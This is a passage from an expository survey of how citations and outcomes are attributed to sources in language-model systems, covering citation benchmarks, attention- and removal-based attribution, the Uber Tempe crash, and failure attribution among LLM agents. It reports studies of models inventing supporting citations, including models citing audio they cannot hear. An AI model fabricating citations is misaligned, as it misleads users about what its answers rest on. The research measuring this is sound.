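Hannah Rashkin and colleagues proposed a basic test for support called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). An annotator decides whether a statement can be understood on its own, and then whether one could truthfully write "According to this source" in front of it. ALCE, a benchmark that Tianyu Gao and colleagues published in 2023, instead uses a language model that predicts whether one text implies another. Nelson Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that generative search engines fully supported fewer than 52% of their statements with accurate citations, according to *MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026), a paper on citing documents that contain images.

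When evaluating citations, choosing what to count matters as much as choosing how to judge it. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has citations for the word "novel" and for the title, which the question already contained, but none for "three months", which is what the user asked for. An average over the citations would still give this answer a high score.

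Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, extend claim-level checks to video, sound and graphs. In their benchmark, MuRGAT, a model has to name the modality and the time span behind each observation. The evaluation has four steps:

1. A language model picks out the sentences that someone could check directly against the inputs. "Crackles are audible" qualifies, but "so antibiotics are reasonable" doesn't, because it is a step of reasoning. Coverage is the share of checkable sentences that have a citation.
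2. Another model splits each cited sentence into its smallest separate facts and replaces pronouns with names. Every fact inherits all the citations of its sentence.
3. A third model compares the facts with the cited segments. Recall is the share of facts that the cited segments fully support when taken together. Precision is the share of fact–citation pairs in which the segment supports the fact.
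4. The final score is coverage times the F1 score of precision and recall.

The precision formula penalizes sentences that combine sources. The clinic's sentence contains two facts and two citations, which make four fact-citation pairs. The recording supports only the crackles and the X-ray only the haze, so two of the four pairs are supported. Recall is therefore 100%, precision 50% and F1 67%, although nobody could improve the citations without splitting the sentence.

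Wan and colleagues scored models on 100 questions from each of two collections, WorldSense and Video-MMMU. WorldSense mainly requires recognising what happens in a video with sound, while Video-MMMU requires more reasoning, often about plots. With ordinary prompting, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest among the models that can process both video and sound, at 69.2 on WorldSense and 56.9 on Video-MMMU.

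On Video-MMMU, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash both answered 86.0% of questions correctly when they had to cite evidence. Pro's total citation score, 41.8, was lower than Flash's because Pro cited evidence for 63.4% of checkable sentences, compared with 88.2% for Flash. The citations Pro did give had a slightly higher F1 than Flash's (67.3 against 64.5). These particular figures therefore don't show what Wan and colleagues conclude, that stronger models often answer from memory and invent supporting citations.

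Models that can process video frames but not sound provide better evidence of invented citations. Up to 31.6% of their references were to the audio. Some of the cited moments may still support the statement, for instance because a speaker's words also appear on screen, but the model can't have heard the audio it cited.

Asking for citations after the answer was complete raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on WorldSense from 51.7 to 65.2, mostly because more sentences received a citation. On Video-MMMU, it lowered the score from 41.8 to 36.9 because the model tended to attach abstract reasoning steps to arbitrary segments. In another approach, the model planned its answer as a small program that searches for evidence. On WorldSense, these programs raised Gemini 3 Flash's citation score by an average of 9.6 points, with a best score of 76.4, but lowered its accuracy by an average of 7.4 points.

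Across 80 human-annotated responses, MuRGAT's overall automatic score correlated with the human score at 0.86. The correlation was 0.97 for coverage, which only requires finding checkable sentences and seeing whether they have citations. It was lower for precision (0.65) and recall (0.59), which depend on judging whether the citations support the sentences. A MuRGAT score can therefore rank models reasonably well even when many of its verdicts on single citations are wrong.

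### Finding the passage or picture in a long document

In MuRGAT the model writes its own answer, whereas *MULTATTNATTRIB* supplies the answer and the task is to find the evidence for it in a document. Its benchmark, MultAttrEval, has 698 questions about 20 PDF files from academia, business, health, law and marketing. A model wrote each question and answer from a chosen passage, image or matching pair, which serves as the correct citation. This makes scoring easy, but a citation to a near-duplicate of the chosen image counts as wrong, and long documents often contain near-duplicates.

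The accompanying method uses the model's attention to find citations instead of asking the model for them. It first replaces the evidence for 90 practice questions with same-sized material from other documents, and selects the attention heads whose attention to that spot falls most. It then runs the model once on the document, question and answer, and cites the images and passages that the selected heads attend to strongly.

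With Qwen3-VL-30B, the attention method gave an F1 of 0.60 for text, 0.78 for images and 0.58 for questions that need both. Prompting the same model for citations gave 0.49, 0.62 and 0.49, and took 15.7 seconds per question instead of 2.2. The claim that the method matches GPT-5.4 is weaker for text. When both used a retriever that preselects passages, GPT-5.4 reached 0.89 and the attention method 0.67.

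Although the method reads the model's internal values, the benchmark tests only whether the evidence supports the answer. The answer is supplied in the prompt and could have come from a person or another model, so the attention shows where Qwen finds matching material, not how the answer was produced. The heads, too, are selected by how the evidence affects their attention, not by how their attention affects an output.

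### Removing sources from a written answer

Testing a source's influence requires an answer that the model generated itself and a way to measure the effect of removing the source. If the model answers again without the source, it may make the same claim in different words. *ContextCite* therefore keeps the original answer and calculates how likely the model would be to write it without the source. The source's leave-one-out score is the drop in log P(*s*), where P(*s*) is the probability that the model writes statement *s* given the sources, the question and the preceding part of the answer. If "crackles are audible" has a probability of 0.8 with the recording and 0.2 without it, the recording scores log 4, or about 1.4.

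This takes one extra run per source, which becomes expensive when every sentence of a long guideline is a source. ContextCite needs fewer:

1. It draws random subsets of the sources, in which each source has an even chance of staying.
2. It runs the model on each subset and records the probability *p* of the original statement.
3. It fits a linear formula to the results, log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] ≈ *b* + Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub>*v*<sub>i</sub>, where *v*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if source *i* is present and 0 if it is missing. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero.
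4. The remaining weights *w*<sub>i</sub> are the attribution scores.

The penalty works because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the answer. Engineers can check the fit by removing new random sets of sources and seeing whether the summed weights predict the order of the resulting probabilities.

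Random subsets also help with duplicates. Suppose the crackles appear in both the doctor's note and the recording, and the statement has a probability of 0.9 if at least one source is present and 0.1 if both are missing. Leave-one-out gives each source a score of zero. In log-odds, the probabilities are 2.2 and −2.2. The average log-odds is 2.2 with the recording present and 0 with it missing, because the note is present in half of those subsets. A linear fit without the penalty gives each source a weight of 2.2. But it would also give each a weight of 2.2 if the probability were 0.9 only when both sources were present, so the weights, like Shapley values, don't distinguish the two cases.

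The influence scores are more useful when someone also checks whether the sources they identify support the statement. If those sources don't support it, the model has probably misread them. A search for supporting passages could miss this error because it would find nothing to show the reader, whereas the influence scores lead to the misread passage. *ContextCite* reports that showing a model the sources behind its own statements greatly improved its ability to tell which statements were correct.

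### From removals to attention

Even 32 extra runs per answer are a lot for a busy service. Attention weights require no extra runs because they come from the one that produced the answer, but averaging them over all heads has proved accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others. One reason is that different heads attend to different things. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives the example of a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 concentrated on the distances 27, 21 and 25 in the match report, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words.

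Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head:

score of source *i* = Σ<sub>h</sub> *θ*<sub>h</sub> *A*<sub>h</sub>(*i*),

where *A*<sub>h</sub>(*i*) is the attention that head *h* gives to the source while the model writes the statement, and *θ*<sub>h</sub> is the learned weight of that head. To find the weights, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove random sets of sources from many training examples and choose the *θ*<sub>h</sub> that best predict the effects. They do this once per model, after which a new answer needs no removals. They report that AT2 does about as well as methods that remove sources for every answer and is several times more efficient. The sources can also be sentences of a model's written reasoning.

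Sound and video make attention harder to interpret. A short passage takes up a few dozen positions in the model's input, but one second of video may take up hundreds. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, divide the input into units: a passage, an image, or about one second of sound or video. They then add up the attention within each unit:

*s*(*U*) = Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>p in U</sub> *a*<sub>t</sub>(*p*),

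where *t* runs over the tokens of a generated sentence, *p* over the positions in unit *U*, and *a*<sub>t</sub>(*p*) is the attention from token *t* to position *p*, averaged over all heads in the last third of the layers.

A common alternative is to link each generated token to the single position with the highest attention. Suppose that a second of video covers 300 positions with an attention of 0.001 each, and one word of the question has 0.1. The word has the highest peak, but the second of video has more attention in total, at 0.3. In a preliminary study of 1,000 questions about videos, ranking seconds by peak attention was no better than chance at identifying those that people had marked as evidence, with an AUC of 0.50 to 0.52, while ranking them by total attention reached 0.60. When the peak could fall anywhere in the prompt, it fell in the text of the question for about 98% of generated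 tokens.

OmniTrace labels a unit as evidence for a sentence if the unit's total is at least 1.5 times the average for the other units of the same modality. It compares units only within a modality because attention to images and attention to text are on different scales. It merges neighbouring seconds into one interval, such as 12–15 s.

### Hiding the evidence and replaying the answer

Yan and colleagues test these scores with a version of leave-one-out that also works for sound and video. They keep the model's answer fixed and replace the highest-ranked units with placeholders of the same length, such as black frames or silence, so that nothing after them shifts in time. They measure how much the answer's average log-probability per token drops, and subtract the drop caused by replacing the same number of random units. They call the difference *lift*.

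The table gives the lift from hiding the top 20% of a clip, or the top two of 15 excerpts (passages and images) from a document. The percentages come from unrounded values where the paper reports them.

| Model and input | Leave-one-out | OmniTrace | OmniTrace as a share of leave-one-out | OmniTrace with trained head weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, video | 0.016 | 0.016 | 96% | 0.014 |
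| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, audio | 0.100 | 0.077 | 77% | 0.081 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, documents | 0.368 | 0.351 | 95% | 0.374 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, video | 0.037 | 0.024 | 65% | 0.067 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, audio | 0.189 | 0.136 | 72% | 0.169 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, documents | 0.451 | 0.105 | 23% | 0.432 |

OmniTrace's headline result is for Qwen2.5-Omni, where it recovers 77% to 96% of leave-one-out's effect from the pass that generates the answer. Leave-one-out needs 41 extra passes per question for video, 17 for audio and 16 for documents. Yan and colleagues chose OmniTrace's settings on video data from Qwen2.5-Omni, and the same settings did much worse on MiniCPM's answers about documents. Learning the weight of each attention head from the effects of removing parts of the input, as in AT2, closed almost all of that gap. About four fifths of the learned weight was on heads outside the last third of the layers,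 so the fixed settings had relied on the wrong part of the network. OmniTrace also had a positive lift on all three kinds of input for a third, larger model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, but there was no leave-one-out result to compare it with.

These percentages, from 77% to 96%, compare the effects of hiding two selections, not how much of the evidence OmniTrace finds. For video, both effects are small because neighbouring seconds look so similar. A lift of 0.016 means that hiding the selected fifth of a video made each token only about 1.6% less likely than hiding a random fifth did. For documents, a lift of 0.351 means that each token became about 30% less likely by the same comparison. At the level of single sentences, OmniTrace's share fell to about 60% for video, while it was 83% for audio and 93% for documents.

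Methods can also exceed leave-one-out. On MiniCPM's videos, OmniTrace with trained weights had 1.8 times the lift of leave-one-out, probably again because of similar seconds. Hiding one second changes little when the next still shows the same scene.

Adding up attention favours units with many tokens. On documents, OmniTrace's scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the number of tokens in an excerpt, compared with 0.09 for leave-one-out. In the clinic, an X-ray takes up far more tokens than "C-reactive protein 240", so its score could be higher for that reason alone. Dividing by the number of tokens overcorrected and favoured short passages. Training the head weights removed most of the correlation, reducing it to 0.08.

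The rankings also differ in how well they match human judgments of support. On documents, an excerpt marked by annotators had a 0.83 chance of ranking above an unmarked one under OmniTrace and a 0.72 chance under leave-one-out, even though hiding leave-one-out's choices affected the model more. Hiding the excerpts that annotators had marked affected Qwen2.5-Omni less than hiding OmniTrace's choices (0.211 against 0.348), but it affected MiniCPM more than three times as much (0.334 against 0.105). Agreement with human citations therefore doesn't reliably show which excerpts influenced the model.

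### When a model's own citations match what it used

A self-citation is a source reference that a model writes as part of its answer. It costs little and works with commercial models. Yan and colleagues tested whether self-citations match what a model uses by asking models to add one after each sentence, then hiding the cited material.

Audio gave the worst results. Qwen2.5-Omni cited a valid time span in only 38% of its answers about sound, and 32 of the 120 answers that contained a span repeated the example from the instructions. When the model did cite a span, hiding the same number of units chosen by OmniTrace had 3.1 times the effect of hiding the cited units. Hiding the spans cited by the other two models also had less effect than hiding OmniTrace's choices, but the gap was smaller (0.064 against 0.098 for MiniCPM, and 0.127 against 0.152 for Qwen3-Omni).

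Asking a model for citations can also change its answer. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on videos fell from 72.3% to 55.3% when it had to cite, and it gave a valid citation in only 31% of cases. An evaluation of these citations is therefore weak evidence about the answers the same model would give without them.

The results for single sentences about documents were nearly the opposite. When MiniCPM cited an excerpt for a sentence, hiding that excerpt lowered the sentence's log-probability per token by 0.907 more than hiding a random one. The difference was 0.736 for excerpts chosen by leave-one-out and 0.159 for those chosen by OmniTrace. MiniCPM's citations were also highly specific, since hiding a cited excerpt affected its sentence far more than the others in the same answer. Even Qwen2.5-Omni, whose document citations did poorly for whole answers, cited excerpts that were more specific to their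 sentences than those chosen by leave-one-out.

The comparison is uneven because the self-citation figures cover only answers with a valid citation, which MiniCPM wrote in a separate run. Those may be the answers that depend most clearly on one excerpt. If the replayed sentences still contained their citation tags, hiding excerpt 3 would also make the tag "3" less likely, which would raise the figure even if the claim itself became no less likely. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that self-citations generally don't reflect what an answer depends on. A clinic might reasonably give some weight to a citation of a guideline passage and much less to one of seconds 12 to 15 of a recording.

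### Citations attached to a finished answer

How a system produces its citations affects what they can show. Some systems write an answer and then search for documents that agree with it. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, because the system retrieves the documents too late for them to affect the answer. They expected more faithful citations from Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. It receives the documents before it answers, though it still writes a version without citations before writing one with them.

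To test whether Command R+ cites by matching words, Wallat and colleagues took a short phrase from one of its cited answers, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a different document, where the phrase alone supported no claim. They then ran the model again and checked whether it cited the altered document for that phrase.

| Document that received the phrase | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
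|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |
| Document that the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |

The abstract describes this result as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. But the figure is only the share of planted phrases that received a citation, among cases where the phrase appeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. It doesn't measure the share of ordinary citations that the model attached to answers from memory. A document about penguins with "Emperor penguin" at the end might also look like genuine, if clumsy, evidence. The low figure for random documents suggests that the model does more than match words.

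Wallat and colleagues also propose changing the relevant fact in the cited document, which would better show whether the model used that document. If the guideline in the clinic's file recommends five days of treatment, an engineer could change it to seven. If the model still writes "five days" and cites the guideline, the new citation is wrong, and the original was probably correct but not faithful.

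Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, build separate measurements of correctness, citation and influence into one system. Each question from the collection HotpotQA requires facts from two documents, and the system retrieves ten. It checks the answer against the expected one and the titles of the cited documents against those that annotators listed as evidence. To measure influence, it removes each document, lets the model answer again and compares the two results:

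φ = 0.8 × (change in the words of the answer) + 0.2 × (change in the set of citations).

Both changes range from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). Each document then gets one of four labels, depending on whether the model cited it and whether φ reaches a threshold.

| | Removing it has a large effect | Removing it has a small effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited but influential | Low influence |

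The grid is useful for organising an audit, although "hallucinated citation" is a harsh name for a document that may be real, relevant and correct. Comparing the answers' words also has an advantage for the clinic because it requires no access to probabilities or attention.

The evidence so far is thin. A small model with 3 billion parameters gave the expected answer to 53.5% of 7,405 questions, and its average F1 for citations was 71.6%. The difference between these figures doesn't count the questions with good citations and a wrong answer, because one is a share of questions and the other is an average score. Faizan and Alharthi take the difference as a sign that there were many such questions, and there may have been. They also switched off the influence measurement for the full run to save time, so the average influence of zero they report doesn't reflect a measurement.

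In the one remaining worked example, the model correctly answered that the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality and cited exactly the right two documents. The system labelled one of them as used and the other as a hallucinated citation, and it labelled seven uncited documents as influential. The scores show a smaller gap between citation and influence than these labels suggest. The average φ over the ten documents was 0.97, and since φ can't exceed 1, every document must have scored at least about 0.65, including the one labelled a hallucinated citation.

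The label depends on a threshold, usually the median for that question, so at least half of the documents always count as influential, and a document can miss the label by being slightly less disruptive than the rest. An average so close to the maximum also suggests that the measure was picking up rewording. "Yes" and "Both were American" share no words, so φ would score them as completely different answers.

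The measure can also miss a document's influence. If removing a document lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.6, a model that always writes the most likely word still answers "yes". Faizan and Alharthi prove that when such a model is confident, any change in its answer reflects a real shift in its probabilities, but they point out that the probabilities may also shift when the answer stays the same. If the clinic's model allows it, comparing the probability of the original answer, as ContextCite does, avoids both problems.

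### Answers that come from memory

Sometimes none of the supplied sources produced a statement. The clinic's model might write "A C-reactive protein level above 200 makes pneumonia likely" when nothing in the woman's file mentions this threshold. ContextCite should then give every source a weight near zero. Leave-one-out scores near zero are less informative, since they could also come from duplicates. It is simpler to hide all the sources at once and calculate

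*D* = log P(*s* | all sources) − log P(*s* | no sources).

If *D* is close to zero, the model would have been about as likely to write the statement without the file.

This check can go wrong if the answer has already mentioned the fact. Suppose the model writes "Her C-reactive protein is 240" and later "A level of 240 is high". The calculation for the later sentence includes the earlier one, so hiding the laboratory report doesn't remove the number 240. The engineer has to apply the check to the first mention, or hide the sources and have the model write the whole answer again.

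A value of *D* near zero also shows only that the model did not need the sources. A model that can name Germany's capital without the document may still have taken the answer from it. Changing "Berlin" to "Bonn" in the document tests whether the answer follows the document or the model's memory when they disagree. If the answer changes to "Bonn", the document can override the model's memory, although the model may not have needed the document in the original case.

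Attention is a weaker signal than the removal test. OmniTrace assigns no evidence to a sentence if no unit stands out, and it left 14% of Qwen2.5-Omni's answers about audio with no evidence at all. But a summary that draws equally on every source would also produce flat scores. A sentence's total attention to the sources had a rank correlation of 0.60 with its measured dependence on them for audio and for documents, but only 0.26 for video. A low total is therefore a reason to run the removal test, but it can't replace the test.

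If the statement did come from memory, the next place to look is the training data. Repeating leave-one-out there would mean retraining the model without each document. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. For a training example *z* and a statement *s*, the estimate is proportional to

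∇*L*(*s*)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*).

Here *L* is the model's loss, ∇*L* describes how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, and *H* describes how the total training loss curves around the trained weights. A positive value means that counting *z* slightly more heavily in training would have made *s* more likely.

In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used approximations to apply the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential passages were more often related to the output by theme than by wording. The method is therefore suitable for finding where a model may have learned a way of reasoning, which a search for matching words would miss.

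However, the estimate describes a small change around one trained model. Juhan Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that for neural networks it can differ considerably from the effect of retraining. Duplicates also cause the same problem here, on a much larger scale. If ten thousand pages include the fact that Berlin is the capital of Germany, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may have an influence near zero even though the model learned the answer from them together.

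OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the full training data of the institute's OLMo models for long word-for-word matches with an output. It displays the matching documents within seconds. A match shows that the text was in the training data, but not that the model wrote it because of that document. The search misses paraphrases, so finding no match doesn't show that the idea was new. It also requires access to the complete training data, which the makers of most commercial models don't publish.

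Neither method shows whether the threshold of 200 is sound. OLMoTrace might find it in a medical journal, an advertisement for a blood test or an article written to dispute it. Influence functions could rank any of these highly, because a document can make the model more likely to produce a phrase without giving a good reason to believe it. The doctor would still need a source she can read and check before relying on the statement, such as a guideline that contains the threshold and applies to patients like this one.

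## Finding which subsystem or agent determined the outcome

A doctor can read a guideline and judge whether it supports a treatment. The software components that use the guideline to produce a recommendation are harder to judge, because each component works on the previous one's output.

Suppose the clinic's system misses a man's pneumonia. To test the inputs, an engineer can blank the X-ray and leave the note unchanged. Subsystems in a chain can't be isolated as easily, because changing the first alters what the second receives, and a later part may correct an earlier error, pass it on or make it worse. Removing a subsystem also tends to stop the whole system. Engineers therefore often use *component repair*, replacing a part's output with a correct one and checking whether the final result improves.

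Unlike a film, a subsystem also has a function, which it can perform perfectly while still passing on an error made elsewhere. Blaming a subsystem therefore involves judging what it should have done as well as finding what changed the output.

### Two faults that hide each other

Suppose the system has three stages. A locator selects the most suspicious part of the film, a classifier names what that part shows, and a final rule raises a flag if the classifier reports pneumonia. The man has a haze in his left lung, but the locator selects part of his shoulder. The classifier correctly reports nothing abnormal there. But even if the locator had selected the haze, the classifier would have mistaken it for an old scar.

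| Repaired part | What the classifier receives | What it reports | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shoulder | Nothing abnormal | No |
| Locator | Haze | Old scar | No |
| Classifier | Shoulder | Nothing abnormal | No |
| Both | Haze | Pneumonia | Yes |

An engineer who repairs each part alone would conclude that neither part matters. If she starts from the fully repaired system and brings back each fault alone, she would find that either fault is enough to lose the flag. Shapley values give each part half of the improvement, as with the flag that needed both sources.

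She could also correct this patient's outcome by changing the final rule to flag everyone with a C-reactive protein level above 200, if his level was that high. But the rule had worked as designed, so a change that fixes the outcome doesn't necessarily identify the part at fault.

The result also depends on what counts as a correct output. In the table, the repaired classifier correctly describes the piece of film it received. If the engineer instead replaced its report with the truth about the patient, the flag would appear, and the classifier would seem to have caused the miss by itself. That repair supplies information the classifier never had. Inserting the truth at a late enough stage overrides every earlier error, which makes the late stage seem responsible for them.

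### Repairing an image captioner by hand

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, applied component repair to a system that captions photographs. A detector lists words for what the image shows. A language model, which doesn't receive the image, turns these words into 500 possible captions. A reranker then compares the captions with the image and picks one. Paid online workers corrected the output of each part for 1,000 images. The researchers fed the corrections back into the system, and workers rated the new captions.

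| Repaired part | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers had expected repairing the detector to help more than repairing the reranker. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the gain from repairing everything, so on average the parts seem to depend little on each other.

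Correcting the detector's errors sometimes made individual captions worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the language model wrote about a person instead of a bear, because it assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses. Correcting only the activities in the detector's lists lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. This drop may be due to chance, but Nushi and colleagues also found that the language model sometimes couldn't build a sensible caption from the corrected words and produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office".

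The type of repair also limits what these gains show. Like the language model, the workers who repaired its output didn't see the image, which kept the repair fair. But they could only delete implausible or badly written captions, not add better ones. For one picture, the list included the word "horse", but no caption described the unusual scene. The language model's 1.5-point gain therefore excludes any improvement that would have come from adding missing captions.

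The reranker had the opposite advantage, because repairing it directly changes the final caption and can hide earlier errors whenever a good caption is still among the top ten. For 19.2% of the images, most workers found no good caption in the top ten. The 15.8-point gain is a good reason to work on the reranker first, but it doesn't show that the reranker made most of the mistakes.

### The crash in Tempe

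On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, reconstructs the last seconds before impact from the car's records.

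| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
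| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Detection worked, in that the radar picked up the woman from about 350 feet away and the system reported no sensor failures. But the system never classified her as a pedestrian, and it discarded her earlier positions every time the classification changed. It therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or travelling along a lane.

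Classification and path prediction failed together. The system might have predicted her path from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, although the goals it could assign to pedestrians did not include crossing away from a crosswalk. The changing classifications might have mattered less if the system had kept her earlier positions. Either change might have been enough to predict the collision in time, but the report includes no separate tests of them.

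The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Because false alarms could make the car brake hard, Uber had designed the system to wait one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent a collision. By then it could not, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

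Removing the one-second delay alone would probably have changed little, because the system also limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when it recognised the emergency. Braking at once within both limits would have cut the speed at impact to about 35 miles per hour, compared with about 17 if braking had reached its maximum instantly.

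The car also had Volvo's emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her. That software combined several changes, so the simulation doesn't show which were needed.

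The operator's job was to watch the road and take over when needed. Uber had reduced the number of operators per car from two to one a few months earlier. A video was streaming on the operator's phone, and she looked down for about five of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculates that full braking within 3.5 seconds of the first detection would have stopped the car in time.

No single repair was enough in the clinic's three-stage example, but in Tempe several changes would probably each have prevented the death, including an attentive operator or active Volvo automatic braking. Component repair therefore identifies several parts and gives no reason to blame only one. The NTSB, which states that it does not assign fault or blame, names the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing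 factors. The simulations and braking calculations alone don't justify ranking the operator first, and that ranking seems to depend partly on what her job was.

### The decisive error

Many newer systems consist of agents, which are language models that can take actions such as searching the web or running code. They work in turns and pass messages to each other. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, apply the idea of component repair to single steps in such a system. A mistake is a *decisive error* if correcting it would turn the failed run into a success. If there are several, the earliest one counts:

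*t*\* = min {*t* : *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ<sup>(t)</sup>) = 0}.

Here τ is the original run, τ<sup>(t)</sup> is the run with step *t* corrected, and *Z* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The agent that acted at step *t*\* is responsible.

The definition leaves open what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues correct the later steps too. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead let the rest of the run unfold from the correction. If the stages of the clinic's system were agents, the locator's error would be decisive under the first version, because correcting it would mean correcting the classifier too. Under the second version, the classifier would still misclassify the haze as a scar, so the run would contain no decisive error.

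When no single correction can reverse a failure, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the step whose correction reduces the failure the most. In the clinic's example, the locator and the classifier tie, because correcting either one alone doesn't change the flag. The method also uses a language model to estimate the outcome if every step up to a given point were correct and the later steps stayed as they were. In the clinic's chain, the outcome would change only after correcting the classifier as well as the locator, which would draw attention to the classifier. Correcting the steps from the end backwards would draw attention to the locator instead.

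Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a failed run might succeed when rerun from the same step without any correction. One successful rerun with a correction is therefore weak evidence that the correction fixed the failure. A proper test would compare success rates over many reruns with and without the correction.

### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark Who&When from 184 failures of 127 systems. One of the systems, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team of five agents. An algorithm assembled each of the others for a particular question. The questions require work such as finding information online.

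Three experts spent a total of 84 hours reading the logs and marking the responsible agent and the decisive step. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled these by discussion. They judged what a correction would have achieved without rerunning the systems, so a method's accuracy on this benchmark measures its agreement with expert opinion.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to find the same agents and steps using three methods. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found an error, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. The table averages the results over hand-built and algorithm-built systems, and over tests where GPT-4o was and wasn't given the correct answer to the question.

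| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The abstract's figures for "the best method", 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps, come from two different methods. Giving the model the whole log worked best for identifying agents but was worse than random for identifying steps. Step accuracy also fell close to zero in the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

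The results were more useful in aggregate. For Magentic-One, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive error. Many verdicts taken together may therefore help an engineer decide which agent to improve, even though a single verdict is too unreliable to depend on when investigating an individual failure.

### Fuller logs and newer methods

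Who&When records what each agent wrote, but not the full instructions and messages it received. If an agent gives a wrong date, it may have misread its source or received the wrong date from another agent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be attributed reliably because these inputs are missing.

The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failures with the agents' full inputs, and lets researchers rerun the systems. The best method without reruns was an agent that searches the log for relevant details. It identified the correct agent in 65.9% of cases and the correct step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%.

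Rerunning the system with trial corrections raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more of the 220 failures. Chen and colleagues tested only a simple version, which picks suspected steps from the log and then checks them, so it may miss a decisive step that it didn't pick.

Errors that take time to show were especially difficult to locate. In Magentic-One, accuracy was 52% for decisive steps in the last third of a run and 8% for those in the first third. A poor plan may look reasonable until a search fails much later. The experts' labels are also uncertain. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

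Liao and colleagues try to separate early errors from their later symptoms. Their method, EMFA, works backward from the wrong answer:

1. It finds the step where the failure becomes visible, and traces which earlier steps supplied the information used there.
2. It marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on, and where they corrected it.
3. It separately looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress.
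4. It selects up to four suspects and asks a language model whether correcting each one would have saved the run.

On Who&When, without access to the correct answers to the tasks, EMFA found the correct step in 32.8% of the hand-built system's failures and 50.0% of the others. The best earlier method reached 29.3% and 45.6%. The hand-built set has only 58 failures, so EMFA's lead there is two cases. EMFA's main results come from GPT-4o. Three newer open models did worse at finding the step, perhaps because EMFA was developed with GPT-4o.

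In the last stage of EMFA, the language model predicts what a correction would have changed, without rerunning anything. The experts made similar predictions when they labelled the logs. A good score therefore shows that the model's predictions match the experts' judgments, but both could be wrong about what a corrected run would have done.

### When a checker misses the error

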